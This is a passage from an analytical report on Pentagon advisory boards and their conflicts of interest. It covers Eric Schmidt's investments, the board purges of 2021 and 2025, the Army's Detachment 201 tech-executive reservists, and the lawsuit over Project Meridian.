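"Undisclosed" can mean hidden from the government or only from the public, because an adviser may report an investment to ethics officials without the public learning of it. Warren accepted that Schmidt had told the government about Beacon, but objected that the public learned of the connection only in 2022. His place on Rebellion's board was already public by then, since Bandler and colleagues had mentioned it in August 2019.

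The law allowed Schmidt to own these stakes, and his position did not bar the companies from bidding. The law did restrict what he could discuss, though probably not his advice on AI spending as a whole. Section 208 treats a company's interests as an official's own if the official is one of its directors. Schmidt was a director of Rebellion, so he had to stay out of any particular matter that would affect the company, whether or not he owned shares in it.

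The case against Schmidt is stronger as a complaint about appearances. Rebellion's founder had led the JEDI project, and in 2019 he was visiting at least one senator's office to argue for a single military cloud while Schmidt sat on the company's board. Warren also quotes Schmidt's boast that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion". The Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns for more openness about the technology industry, argues in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that he helped to shape the 2022 law on semiconductor manufacturing, which could benefit his investments. Its *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that his private foundation had put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, and presents this as part of a pattern of links with China's AI industry at a time when he was warning the government about China.

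An investor who believes that AI will decide the contest with China would naturally invest in AI companies and urge the government to spend more on AI, so Schmidt's opinions could have led to his investments just as easily as the reverse. He was also very rich before he invested in any of the three start-ups. His Alphabet shares alone were worth about $5.3 billion in June 2022, according to Northrop. His wealth makes it less likely that he shaped advice to help a small company, but it does not reduce his interest in the growth of AI as a whole.

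John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, the privacy group that had sued the NSCAI, made a different objection. He told Northrop that he welcomed recommendations from industry, but that "the industry has been steering the ship" and too much of federal AI policy depended on one person with a vested interest. Disclosure would not resolve this objection, because a person can fully disclose his interests and still have too much influence.

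### Warren's ten questions

Warren asked Austin for answers by 17 January 2023. Most of the ten questions concerned what DoD had done about conflicts:

- whether it had given Schmidt or other members of the two bodies any waivers of ethics rules;
- whether it had asked members to sell investments or stay out of meetings;
- whether it knew what Innovation Endeavors owned, and whether anyone had advised Schmidt to recuse himself or sell because of Beacon;
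- whether it had received complaints other than Laster's.

DoD has not published a reply to the letter. Senator Warren's office (2023) referred to the letter in a press release the following July but did not mention an answer, though DoD may have replied privately. The letter includes no response from Rebellion, Duality or Beacon.

When Northrop asked about conflicts of interest in 2022, before the two investigations, Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had "answered the call to serve" under three presidents and that his "charitable efforts" complied with all legal and ethical requirements. The statement does not cover his investments, which were the subject of the complaints.

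Without the answers, nobody outside the government can tell whether Schmidt ever withdrew from a discussion because of these companies. Recusals need not be in writing, though any waivers should be on file. If DoD gave him no waiver, then either he stayed out of every discussion that mattered to the companies, the discussions were too broad or too remote from them for section 208 to apply, or he broke the law.

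## Advisory boards dismissed and rebuilt, 2021 to 2026

Most of Elizabeth Warren's ten questions concerned how DoD controlled its advisers' conflicts of interest. A defense secretary can also control advisers much more bluntly, by dismissing nearly all of them at once, as Lloyd Austin did in 2021 and Pete Hegseth did in 2025. Each then chose new members.

### Austin's review

Austin was partly reacting to changes made in the last two months of Trump's first term, when the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, replaced long-serving members of several boards with supporters of the president. Nine people left the Defense Business Board and eleven joined, including Trump's former campaign manager Corey Lewandowski, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House fires Defense Business Board members and installs Corey Lewandowski*. Eleven members of the Defense Policy Board lost their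 seats, including former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright.

Eight days after the Senate confirmed him, Austin suspended the boards and ordered a "zero-based review", in which each board had to justify its existence. He wrote in his memorandum of 30 January, the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), that DoD had to check that each committee offered "appropriate value" and served the department's strategic priorities. He did not mention Miller, but officials said at the time that Miller's late burst of replacements had driven the decision, according to The Independent's *Pentagon restarts 16 advisory boards after 7-month pause* (2021). By dismissing everybody, Austin could remove more than 30 of Miller's choices without saying what was wrong with any of them, but he also lost many advisers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

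The review covered 42 boards with more than 600 members. Austin removed all members of 31 boards, including the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), and kept the members of six others, most of whom the president or Congress had appointed. The remaining five boards had no members or had finished their work. Officials could not say exactly how many people were removed, only that it was "hundreds".

On 2 September 2021 Austin allowed 16 boards to restart, and his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, hoped that all 42 would be active by the end of the year, according to Air Force Magazine (2021). The women's advisory committee, DACOWITS, had Austin's approval from August 2021 but could not resume until it had an amended charter and new members. Its *Suspension of Work* is dated February 2022. ExecutiveGov's *Lloyd Austin OKs 9 More DOD Advisory Boards* lists the DIB in a second batch of nine boards. The DIB was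 working again by October 2022, about 20 months after its members left.

DoD did not plan to consult the departing members during the review because officials now regarded them as private citizens. Some could apply to return, but the members had no formal say in whether their boards should continue, even though they knew best what had happened to the boards' earlier advice.

### Hegseth's review

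In February 2025 DoD gave its boards about a week to justify themselves, according to Seck's *DOD advisory committees must prove ‘warrior ethos’ in new directive*. On 7 March Hegseth's chief of staff ordered a 45-day review and paused most of the boards' work. The order, which DoD attached to its *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), opens with almost the same sentence as Austin's memorandum but differs in what the boards had to prove. Each needed a page on how its advice had benefited the country and how it fitted the president's goals and Hegseth's priorities, including "restoring the warrior ethos".

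Hegseth dismissed the members on 23 April, writing that DoD needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". The boards' sponsoring offices had two days to tell them. The order spared members appointed by the president or Congress, according to Maher (2025) in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*. Hegseth's deputy could also keep members a board needed for national security reasons.

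| | Austin, 2021 | Hegseth, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Check each board's value and fit with strategy | The same, then "fresh thinking" |
| Order of events | Dismissals first, review afterwards | Review first, then dismissals |
| Boards reviewed | 42 | More than 40 |
| Members dismissed | "Hundreds" of more than 600 | No total in Hegseth's order |
| Time to leave | 17 days | Two days |
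| First large restart | 16 boards, after about seven months | 39 boards in phases, from September 2025 |

In May an official recommended ending 14 of the boards. On 8 September Hegseth restored all but two, according to Military Times' *In reversal, Pentagon keeps women's advisory group, adds four more* (2025). Nine days later he ended one of the restored boards, the women's committee. Officials called its agenda "divisive", according to Military Times' *Hegseth terminates women's advisory group, slams 'divisive' agenda* (2025). The dismissals of individual members were more lasting, which suggests that he cared more about changing the members than closing the boards.

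The September memorandum also listed a new board to advise DoD's senior AI official. Congress had required the board, but DoD had not yet set it up.

### What happened to the ethics rules

Neither review led to any publicly known change in the conflict-of-interest rules. Austin required that appointments comply with existing law, that boards work from written instructions, and that nobody start before DoD had properly appointed them. He or Hicks would approve every member, but an older DoD memorandum had already reserved that power for the secretary and deputy secretary.

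Warren (2021) supported Austin's dismissal of advisory board members and urged him to go further without waiting for Congress. She wanted strict recusal rules, limits on members' work for foreign governments, and disclosure of lobbying by members and lobbying directed at them. In December 2022 she was still asking DoD whether the review of the boards had changed any policy, oversight procedure or guidance, and DoD has not published an answer. Senator Charles Grassley called it "questionable" for DoD to put Sally Donnelly on the Defense Business Board after her dealings with Amazon as James Mattis's adviser.

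The criteria for the 2025 review were compliance with executive orders, strategic fit, benefit, cost and membership, and did not include conflicts of interest. The ethics guide that DoD posted for members of its new innovation board in 2026 dates from January 2024 (Department of Defense (2024)), before Hegseth cleared the boards. The main rule that changed was the government-wide FACA regulation, which the General Services Administration cut back in December 2025.

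### From Bloomberg's board to a merged one

After the first dismissals, Austin chose Michael Bloomberg, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, to lead the DIB. The board's members again came largely from business and investment, and included Reid Hoffman, who was on Carter's original list. Like Schmidt's board, it met in public.

Bloomberg's board publicly called for a larger Defense Innovation Unit in January 2025. Hegseth dismissed the board's members three months later, so none remained to follow up on what DoD had done with the advice.

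On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved merging the DIB with the Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB). The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) blamed an "alphabet-soup era of indecisive overlapping groups" for delays. MeriTalk reported that officials at the Pentagon's technology office promised "a single, authoritative voice on innovation".

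The Defense Innovation Board (DIB) and the Defense Science Board overlapped, most obviously in their advice on software. But the DIB repeated the Defense Science Board's advice because DoD had not acted on it, and a merger doesn't make officials more likely to follow recommendations. Two separate boards can also disagree, which lets a defense secretary see that a question is harder than it looks.

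The Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) announced the merger in February. Under its charter, the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board may have up to 40 members and reports to the secretary or deputy secretary through the under secretary for research and engineering. It may not advise on individual procurements, and officials may not give it a task that would involve a member personally in one. DoD expects it to meet four times a year and cost about $7.1 million annually. The charter provides for two permanent subcommittees, one on strategic options and one on innovation. Neither subcommittee's remit mentions ethics, although a former senior defense official told Defense One that the board should study the ethics of AI along with its energy needs and research.

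By May 2026 the board had 33 members, including eight retired officers and 15 people with doctorates. Christopher Miller, whose appointees Austin removed in 2021, is also a member. The Department of War (2026) listed the members without their employers, so outsiders cannot tell from the list how many have a financial interest in what the board discusses.

When Hegseth created the new board, it was unclear whether it would meet in public, as the DIB had, or in private, as the Defense Science Board usually did. In May it held a three-day meeting behind closed doors. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) explained that classified material was too intertwined with the rest to separate. The subject was a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, so secrecy was reasonable. The board's next announced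 task, on delivering and securing software, will be a better test of its openness, because the DIB studied software largely in public.

### The new Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board had no announced members for 14 months. Hegseth renewed its charter in August 2025 and announced 15 members on 29 June 2026, with former trade representative Robert Lighthizer as chair and former senator Norm Coleman as vice chair.

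The renewal notice from the Department of Defense (2025) allows up to 20 members, who are unpaid and serve mostly as special government employees. The board reports to the secretary and deputy secretary through the under secretary for policy. Its remit includes strategy, regional policy and the modernization of the armed forces, so it can affect demand for weapons without discussing contracts.

The Defense Policy Board's best-known member from the technology industry is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has invested in the drone makers Skydio and Shield AI, the weapons company Anduril, and the unmanned-ship builder Saronic. It also holds stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026). Andreessen has argued against regulating AI, partly because he says the United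 States must beat China.

### Counting the members with industry ties

Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* became the standard account of the board's conflicts. The article's claim is looser than its headline: at least eight of the 15 members have close ties to the defense industry and foreign governments. The Department of War's official list confirms that all eight are members but doesn't give their employers. The table sorts the eight by the ties Responsible Statecraft reported. Garcia's current job comes from Noon Post's *Who influences the Pentagon?* (2026).

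| Member | Reported tie | Link to military industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theo Wold | Senior counselor at Palantir | Works for a supplier |
| Marc Andreessen | Partner in a venture firm | Invests in suppliers |
| Christopher Williams | Runs a consulting firm | Clients include large defense contractors |
| Michael Pillsbury | Senior fellow at a consulting firm | The firm focuses on defense and AI |
| Mike Garcia | Former Raytheon executive, now at a consulting firm | Former employee of a supplier |
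| Blake Masters | Invests in and advises technology start-ups | No military supplier named |
| Tom Feddo | Founded a national security consulting firm | No military supplier named |
| Norm Coleman | Lobbyist for Saudi Arabia | Foreign government, not industry |

On this evidence, only Wold currently works for a military supplier. Five of the 15 members have a reported link to the industry, and the total reaches eight only if it includes Coleman, who has a foreign client, and two people whose clients or investments are unknown. The true number could be higher than five because consulting firms rarely name all their clients. Noon Post reports that another member, the retired admiral Chas Richard, heads a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon, but it is a shaky source because it twice gets Feddo's name wrong.

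A third is close to the proportion in 2003, when the Center for Public Integrity found that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to defense contractors. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a tie, but the problem seems to be much older than Silicon Valley's interest in the Pentagon. Williams served on both boards, and his firm won business from Boeing and Northrop Grumman during his first term.

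Critics of the headline count still have good reason to worry about Andreessen. Section 208 would let him discuss broad policy, such as American strategy in Asia. But a proposal to buy more unmanned ships would affect only a few companies, including Saronic, so he would need to leave that discussion or get a waiver.

The public cannot easily check whether that happens, because members' financial reports are confidential. Noon Post found no public recusals or waivers for the new members by 15 July, but that was only 16 days after Hegseth announced them, and the board may not have met yet. Coleman's work is easier to follow because foreign agents must register with the Justice Department. His latest personal filing, a month before his appointment, concerned Venezuela.

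### Independence and balance

Members of both boards serve terms of one to four years, but DoD must renew their appointments every year. A secretary can therefore quietly drop a critic by letting an appointment lapse. Members know this, but the threat is weak against people like Bloomberg or Andreessen, who are unpaid and have little need for the seat.

The choice of members probably matters more. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026) describes how DoD fills the seats. Senior career and political officials suggest names, the board's federal officer shortens the list, and the under secretary reviews it with the secretary's adviser on White House appointments. Lawyers check the nominees before the secretary or deputy decides, and members file their financial disclosures only afterwards. DoD may also change the membership to suit a particular task.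 This is useful when a study of missile ranges needs different experts from a study of software, but it also lets officials pick people whose conclusions they can predict.

FACA requires a fair balance of points of view, which DoD's plan treats mostly as a matter of education and professional experience. A board could satisfy the plan with engineers, investors and retired colonels who all want the military to buy more commercial technology.

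The Defense Policy Board has become less politically mixed. In 2024 its members included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Eric Edelman, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush. The members Hegseth appointed are mainly Trump allies, though they do not agree on everything. One, the magazine editor Daniel McCarthy, saw "no reason" for American involvement in the 2025 war with Iran. The American Conservative's *Andreessen, Anton, Masters Headline Conservative Defense Policy Board* noted that McCarthy and another new member, Rachel Bovard, sit on the board of the magazine's publisher.

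There is a reasonable case for letting each secretary choose their own advisers. The boards can only advise, and a secretary who distrusts them will ignore them. Advisers left over from a previous administration also have no mandate to resist the program of a secretary picked by an elected president. Without the power to dismiss, Austin would have had to keep Miller's last-minute appointees. Ash Carter had helped choose the DIB's first members and had acted quickly on their advice.

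This argument supports choosing trusted advisers more than it supports emptying every board at once. Trust matters less for a board that studies missile ranges than for one that advises on strategy. Hegseth also signed his AI strategy in January 2026, before the merged board existed and while the Defense Policy Board had no announced members, so he evidently did not need either board to change policy. Officials can hear from industry in other ways, and a lawsuit will test whether FACA covers one of them, Project Meridian.

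Staggered terms would largely meet both a new secretary's need to choose advisers and the board's need for continuity. If a quarter of the seats opened each year, a new secretary could fill half the board within two years, while the remaining members could follow up on its earlier recommendations. The charters already allow four-year terms, so a secretary could stagger them without a new law, but a successor could abandon the practice just as easily.

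## Technology executives commissioned as Army Reserve officers

In June 2025, seven weeks after Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, its part-time force. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps, named after the code a web server returns when it has created something new. The unit would bring in senior executives as part-time advisers and encourage others to serve "without leaving their careers", according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Three more executives joined a year later.

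| Officer | Joined | Civilian job on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| Andrew Bosworth | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| Kevin Weil | June 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI (he had left that post by June 2026) |
| Bob McGrew | June 2025 | Adviser at the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab; former chief research officer, OpenAI |
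| Dane Knecht | June 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company |
| Sam Pullara | June 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures, an investment firm |
| Serkan Piantino | June 2026 | Co-founder of Facebook's AI research group; former vice president, Reddit |

Planning for the unit began before Hegseth became defense secretary. Brynt Parmeter, DoD's first chief talent officer, led its creation after meeting Sankar at a conference in early 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Silicon Valley execs sworn in to US Army reserves specialist unit*. The defense secretary's office offered the idea to the armed services, and the Army volunteered to try it. Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025) cites a Wired report that the Army held no open call for the first positions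 and that Sankar helped recruit the other three officers. McGrew had previously worked at Palantir. An Army spokesman said the unit was open to people without senior jobs in industry, and the Army set up a website for applicants. However, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) described a program for people "at the executive or C-suite level".

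### Hours, training and rank

Army spokesman Steve Warren said in June 2025 that the executives would serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year, like other reservists, which is about 38 days a year. Baker (2026) reports in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit as reservist senior officers* that the actual minimum is 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and that members can work some of those hours remotely.

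They also train less than most new officers. Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels* reported that the first four would get up to two weeks of online and in-person instruction in fitness, marksmanship and Army customs. They would skip the Army's fitness test and the six-week course that many directly commissioned officers attend, although officials had earlier said they would do both.

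Officers usually reach lieutenant colonel in the second decade of their careers and typically command a battalion of 300 to 1,000 soldiers. The executives advise senior Army leaders and are unlikely to command anyone. Any colonel outranks them, and Warren played down their position, saying "they're not senior leaders—they're lieutenant colonels." But when they visit a unit, they outrank its captains and majors, who may hesitate to contradict them.

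It is unclear whether the executives could be sent to war. Computer Weekly reported that the Army had confirmed it would not deploy them to any theater of war. Later, in an interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called them "deployable assets" who could be shot at. Both statements could be true if the Army has the legal power to send them but no plan to do so.

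### What they have worked on

When the first four executives took the oath, the Army had not decided which projects to give them. A year later, it credited them with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in Army arsenals and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Miller said they had helped the Army place software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, look for ways to make critical munitions faster, and adapt work on self-driving cars to robots that fly or travel by sea.

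The Army officially credited the executives, but this is weak evidence of their influence because it named only subjects, not a decision that they had changed. When DefenseScoop asked for more detail, a spokesperson repeated the list of subjects in the press release.

### An officer's legal position

Advisory committee members are civilians who can turn down a task or resign at any time. A reserve officer on duty is subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law, which punishes disobeying a lawful order and using contemptuous words about the president or the defense secretary. An officer's resignation also takes effect only if the Army accepts it. Defense Innovation Board members had to offer independent judgment, whereas Sankar in uniform advises people who can give him orders. In practice, he has little to fear from them because he doesn't depend on an Army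 career.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act almost certainly does not apply to the detachment, because it exempts groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials, and a reserve officer's appointment has no fixed end. A court might still scrutinize the arrangement because members serve only 14 days a year, and the ruling against the National Security Commission on AI cited the risk that agencies would use very short appointments to escape the Act. But the detachment is also a military unit whose members can advise separately, which makes it look less like a committee. As things stand, it has none of an advisory committee's transparency duties, so outsiders depend on press releases and interviews to learn what its members advise.

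For conflict-of-interest purposes, federal law treats a reserve officer on active duty solely for training as a special government employee, the same category as most committee members. A reservist who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended duty counts as a regular official. The executives serve 112 hours a year, so they are very likely special government employees, as Ithildin's *Detachment 201*, an unsigned web page, also concludes. That status lets them keep their company salaries, but section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, still applies to them.

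The law is stricter for the officers than for committee members in one respect. Committee members may discuss a matter that affects their employer just as it affects other companies in its class, but that exemption covers only committees under the Act, not Army units. Suppose Ruth Calder, the hypothetical cloud executive, joined the detachment instead of a board. If lawyers classed a plan to move Army data to commercial clouds as a matter of general applicability, she would have to stay out of it or get a waiver, and she could not use the more generous waiver test for committee members.

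### How the Army keeps them out of contracts

The Army's position from the start was that the executives were "not making acquisition decisions", as Warren put it. A spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop in June 2026 that they were "legally barred from the vendor selection process". They must withdraw from any matter that affects their financial interests. They file the same confidential disclosure form as committee members and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each of their tasks beforehand.

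The review of each task is the most useful of these safeguards because it can catch a problem before any advice is given, while section 208 punishes people afterwards. The Army seems to have applied the review broadly to Sankar. Miller said that Sankar could not work on any AI program in his reserve role but had helped with how the Army manages talented people. This restriction goes well beyond what section 208 requires and leaves the Army with little use of the skills it recruited. The U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Soldiers front and center of Army's new Detachment 201* (2025) introduced him as an expert in AI, data and business software.

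The ban on choosing vendors covers only the last stage of a purchase, after officials have decided what the Army needs and written the requirements. A strategy for autonomous systems can shape both the needs and the requirements. Howard told Baker that the officers were "directly advising our teams in making technical system changes", which is closer to choosing products than brainstorming with generals is. Section 208 also applies at these earlier stages, but only if the lawyers recognize the task as a particular matter.

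They also have many holdings to check. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* put Sankar's Palantir stock and options at more than $200 million, and Task & Purpose found that he had sold $367 million of shares in 2024. Beyond his interests in his employer, Weil held nearly $7 million of stock in Planet Labs, a satellite imaging company, and the Army lists satellites among his fields of expertise. Pullara may be the hardest case because his firm invests in start-ups, and the exemption for small shareholdings does not cover stakes in private companies.

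All of these checks are internal to the Army. On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments, according to MeriTalk. The group warned in its letter that the officers might use their positions or nonpublic information to help their companies. The Next Web reported no result when it described the request a year later.

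### Objections and replies

Steven Levy of Wired argued that the executives' employers "will undoubtedly benefit" from what the executives learn inside the Army. The Army's safeguards address this objection least well. Federal ethics rules forbid using nonpublic information for private gain, but an executive who has spent a week with an infantry division will remember what its soldiers complained about. A lawyer can keep Sankar out of a meeting about AI, but an executive who attends only recruiting meetings will still learn where the Army is short of programmers.

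The Pentagon already gives some suppliers this sort of knowledge. Contractors' engineers work alongside military units, and the Defense Innovation Board toured bases in 2016. The detachment, by contrast, gives it to only seven people, one of whom helped recruit three of the others. Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told Computer Weekly that judging whether unproven systems worked was also harder if executives of the companies selling them held senior military roles. Warren replied that the Army wanted competition, so favoritism was not in its interest. That is true of the Army as an institution, but conflict-of-interest rules exist because individual advisers may have other interests.

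The second complaint concerns rank. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that the arrangement smacked of "cosplaying". The executives receive salutes but do not face the same risks as other reservists. She also thought that people with no experience of the Army's values might misunderstand the moral weight of the work, and that the unit blurred the line between civilians and the military. (Theories of civilian control, which mostly concern officers' influence on civilians, have less to say about suppliers who become officers.)

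The Army already commissions doctors, lawyers, chaplains and veterinarians directly from civilian life. Most of them start as captains or majors and go through their own initial training, according to Task & Purpose. Miller said that the law allows a higher rank for people with enough education and expertise, and that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform. Weil also said it mattered to wear the same uniform and to have taken the same oath as the troops. The uniform and the oath are good reasons for a commission, but they would be the same for a captain. The high rank makes more sense for dealing with generals, although Eric Schmidt was able to do that as a civilian. Lieutenant colonel is also the highest reserve rank that the president can grant without the Senate's consent, but that may not be why the Army chose it.

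The main defense of the detachment is that the Army needs rare skills it cannot get in the usual way. Few people who have run AI research at a leading company would give up that job for an officer's pay, but a part-time commission lets them keep it. Shannon French, a military ethicist, told USA Today that the move owed less to military needs than to "the tremendous AI hype" from the executives' own companies, in remarks reproduced in Case Western Reserve University's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*. The Army does need software and drones, whatever the companies say about AI, but its case would be stronger if it had first listed the skills it lacked and then looked for people who had them.

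Sankar argued in an essay for the Free Press that the country's leading technologists were "too often absent" from the rooms where officials make national security decisions. He also wrote that it would have been "unthinkable" a decade earlier for so many of them to side openly with the military. Just under nine years before the essay, Ash Carter had named executives from Google, Amazon and Instagram to the Defense Innovation Board.

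Colonel Dave Butler, the Army chief of staff's spokesman, defended the commissions on historical grounds in Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (2025): "We've done this over and over when our nation needed top talent." He added that the Army used to do it in wartime and was now doing it ahead of a war. The best-known precedent is William Knudsen, whom the Army made a lieutenant general in 1942 to oversee weapons production. But Knudsen had resigned as president of General Motors in 1940 and worked for the government full time, so his case is a precedent for giving a businessman high rank but not for letting him keep his company job.

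Parmeter's own comparison fits even less well. He told reporters that he wanted "an Oppenheimer-like situation", but Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as a civilian. The Army had planned to make him a lieutenant colonel but dropped the idea when other physicists objected to working under military discipline.

### The companies' contracts since June 2025

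Palantir has gained the most Army business of the companies involved. In 2025 the Army awarded it a contract for data integration, analytics and AI tools worth up to $10 billion, though without a promise to spend that much, according to Toh and Ayoub. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead work on the shared data foundation of its new command-and-control system, with Palantir taking part (Bennet 2026, *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization*). Two months later the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed $244 million from the wider Pentagon to Palantir through 2027 (Jamison 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*).

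Meta's main interest was in headsets that show soldiers digital information over their view of the battlefield. The Army began developing these with Microsoft in 2018 and later gave the company a production contract worth up to $22 billion, but reassigned the work to Anduril after Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype. When Bosworth joined the detachment, Meta and Anduril were competing as a team for the next version. Anduril later won a $159 million deal, and a rival, Rivet, won one worth $195 million, according to DefenseScoop. The Army Reserve lists virtual and augmented reality among Bosworth's fields, so its lawyers most needed to keep him away from this program.

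In the summer of 2025, OpenAI received a $200 million agreement from DoD, not the Army, to prototype advanced AI. Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements in the same round, though none had anyone in the detachment. Thinking Machines Lab, founded that year, had no military contracts when McGrew joined.

None of this shows that the commissions brought in business. Palantir had been winning large Army contracts since 2019, and its share of military revenue was already growing quickly. The Army's civilian leaders also wanted to buy from newer companies before the executives were commissioned. In May 2025 the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said he would count it as a success if one of the big traditional contractors went out of business within two years. President Trump's nominee for the Army's second-highest civilian post, Michael Obadal, worked for Anduril. Officials at that level can change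 what the Army buys without help from a Reserve lieutenant colonel.

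## Project Meridian and the lawsuit over it

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of what American forces will need to win future wars, in a speech to junior officers and non-commissioned officers at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. He gave the study to a new group, although he had two newly rebuilt boards that could have studied future weapons. Two of the group's three leaders run companies that sell to the Pentagon: Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, and Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril. The third is Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House of Representatives from 1995 to 1999. Less than five weeks after the announcement, three watchdog groups asked a federal court to stop the study.

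### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth's memorandum told participants to identify the weapons and technologies troops will need and to propose "actionable solutions" for developing, testing and fielding them. According to Stanciuc's *Project Meridian* (2026), the memorandum lists artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy (such as lasers), robotics and biotechnology as the fields that will change how wars are fought. Hegseth also told the Joint Staff and the armed services to be ready to connect their own research to the project. The project's scope ranges from underground warfare to the space between the Earth and the Moon, according to IANS's *Elon Musk to co-lead Pentagon study on future of warfare* (2026). DoD will publish an unclassified report and keep a classified annex.

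Hegseth said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies". That claim is hard to defend, because deciding to prepare for fighting near the Moon is a strategy.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, oversees the study. He told reporters in December 2025 that he wanted to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). The remark shows that he admires these companies, but not that he wants to protect them, because five more would compete with the existing ones.

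The group first met on the day of the announcement and had held at least two meetings by 2 November. Its findings are due on 28 January 2027. By comparison, the Defense Innovation Board took 15 months to write five AI ethics principles.

Michael could have given the work to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which reports through him. Speed and the publicity that comes with Musk are more likely reasons he didn't than the need for secrecy, since the board had already met behind closed doors in May.

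### The leaders' companies and the weapons under study

Demarest describes SpaceX as the backbone of American national security launches and says Anduril makes jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Several subjects in Hegseth's memorandum and announcement closely match the two companies' businesses.

| Subject of the study | Related business of a co-leader |
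|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, won a DoD agreement in 2025 to prototype advanced AI. Anduril leads work on the data foundation of the Army's new command system. |
| Autonomy and robotics | Anduril makes drones for the military. Tesla is developing humanoid robots, though mainly for civilian use. |
| Space between the Earth and the Moon | SpaceX launches military satellites. |
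| Directed energy | Lasers that shoot down drones would compete with Anduril's interceptors. |

The last row shows that an adviser can have a stake in a technology that his company doesn't sell. If the study found that lasers will soon stop drones more cheaply than missiles do, Anduril could lose business.

McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, reported for NPR that both companies could benefit from recommendations on autonomous weapons. Demand for such weapons is already likely to grow. In the same speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to set up by October 2027. Its officers will be choosing equipment soon after Meridian reports. A general call for more drones would also help Anduril's rivals, so a recommendation for drones of a size and range that only one or two companies could supply would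 be more troubling.

The study has more than a dozen other members. DoD describes its outside experts as coming from academia, policy and industry. According to CREW's *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026), the other members also have substantial financial interests in the recommendations.

### What the three groups claim

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued DoD, Hegseth and Michael on 2 November in the federal district court in Washington. Their *Complaint* (2026) rests on the claim that Meridian is a federal advisory committee. Hegseth created it, DoD's leaders direct it, and its members include people from outside government, whom he described as "top technologists, innovators, business leaders, policy makers, and national security experts". If the court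 rejects this claim, the other claims also fail.

The groups also claim that DoD created the committee improperly, without the charter and written justification that FACA and its regulations require. If FACA applies, this claim would be very hard for DoD to rebut. The justification would also be awkward to write, because DoD would have to explain why its existing boards couldn't do the study.

The secrecy claim is almost as simple. The members met in private without public notice, and DoD has not released their records. Classified discussions could lawfully stay closed, but DoD has promised a public report, so at least some of the discussion behind it could presumably take place in public.

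The fourth claim, about balance, is the least certain in law. According to the complaint, the members include no "countervailing voices" on the risks and costs of relying on AI in war. POGO points to its own expert William Hartung, who has written three books on defense contracting, as someone whose view the panel lacks. When Public Citizen sued over the balance of a food safety committee in the 1980s, one of the three appeals judges in Washington thought courts could not enforce the duty of balance, another thought the committee was balanced enough, and the third thought it was not. In 2020, however, John Bates, a district judge in Washington, enforced the duty against a Justice Department commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement.

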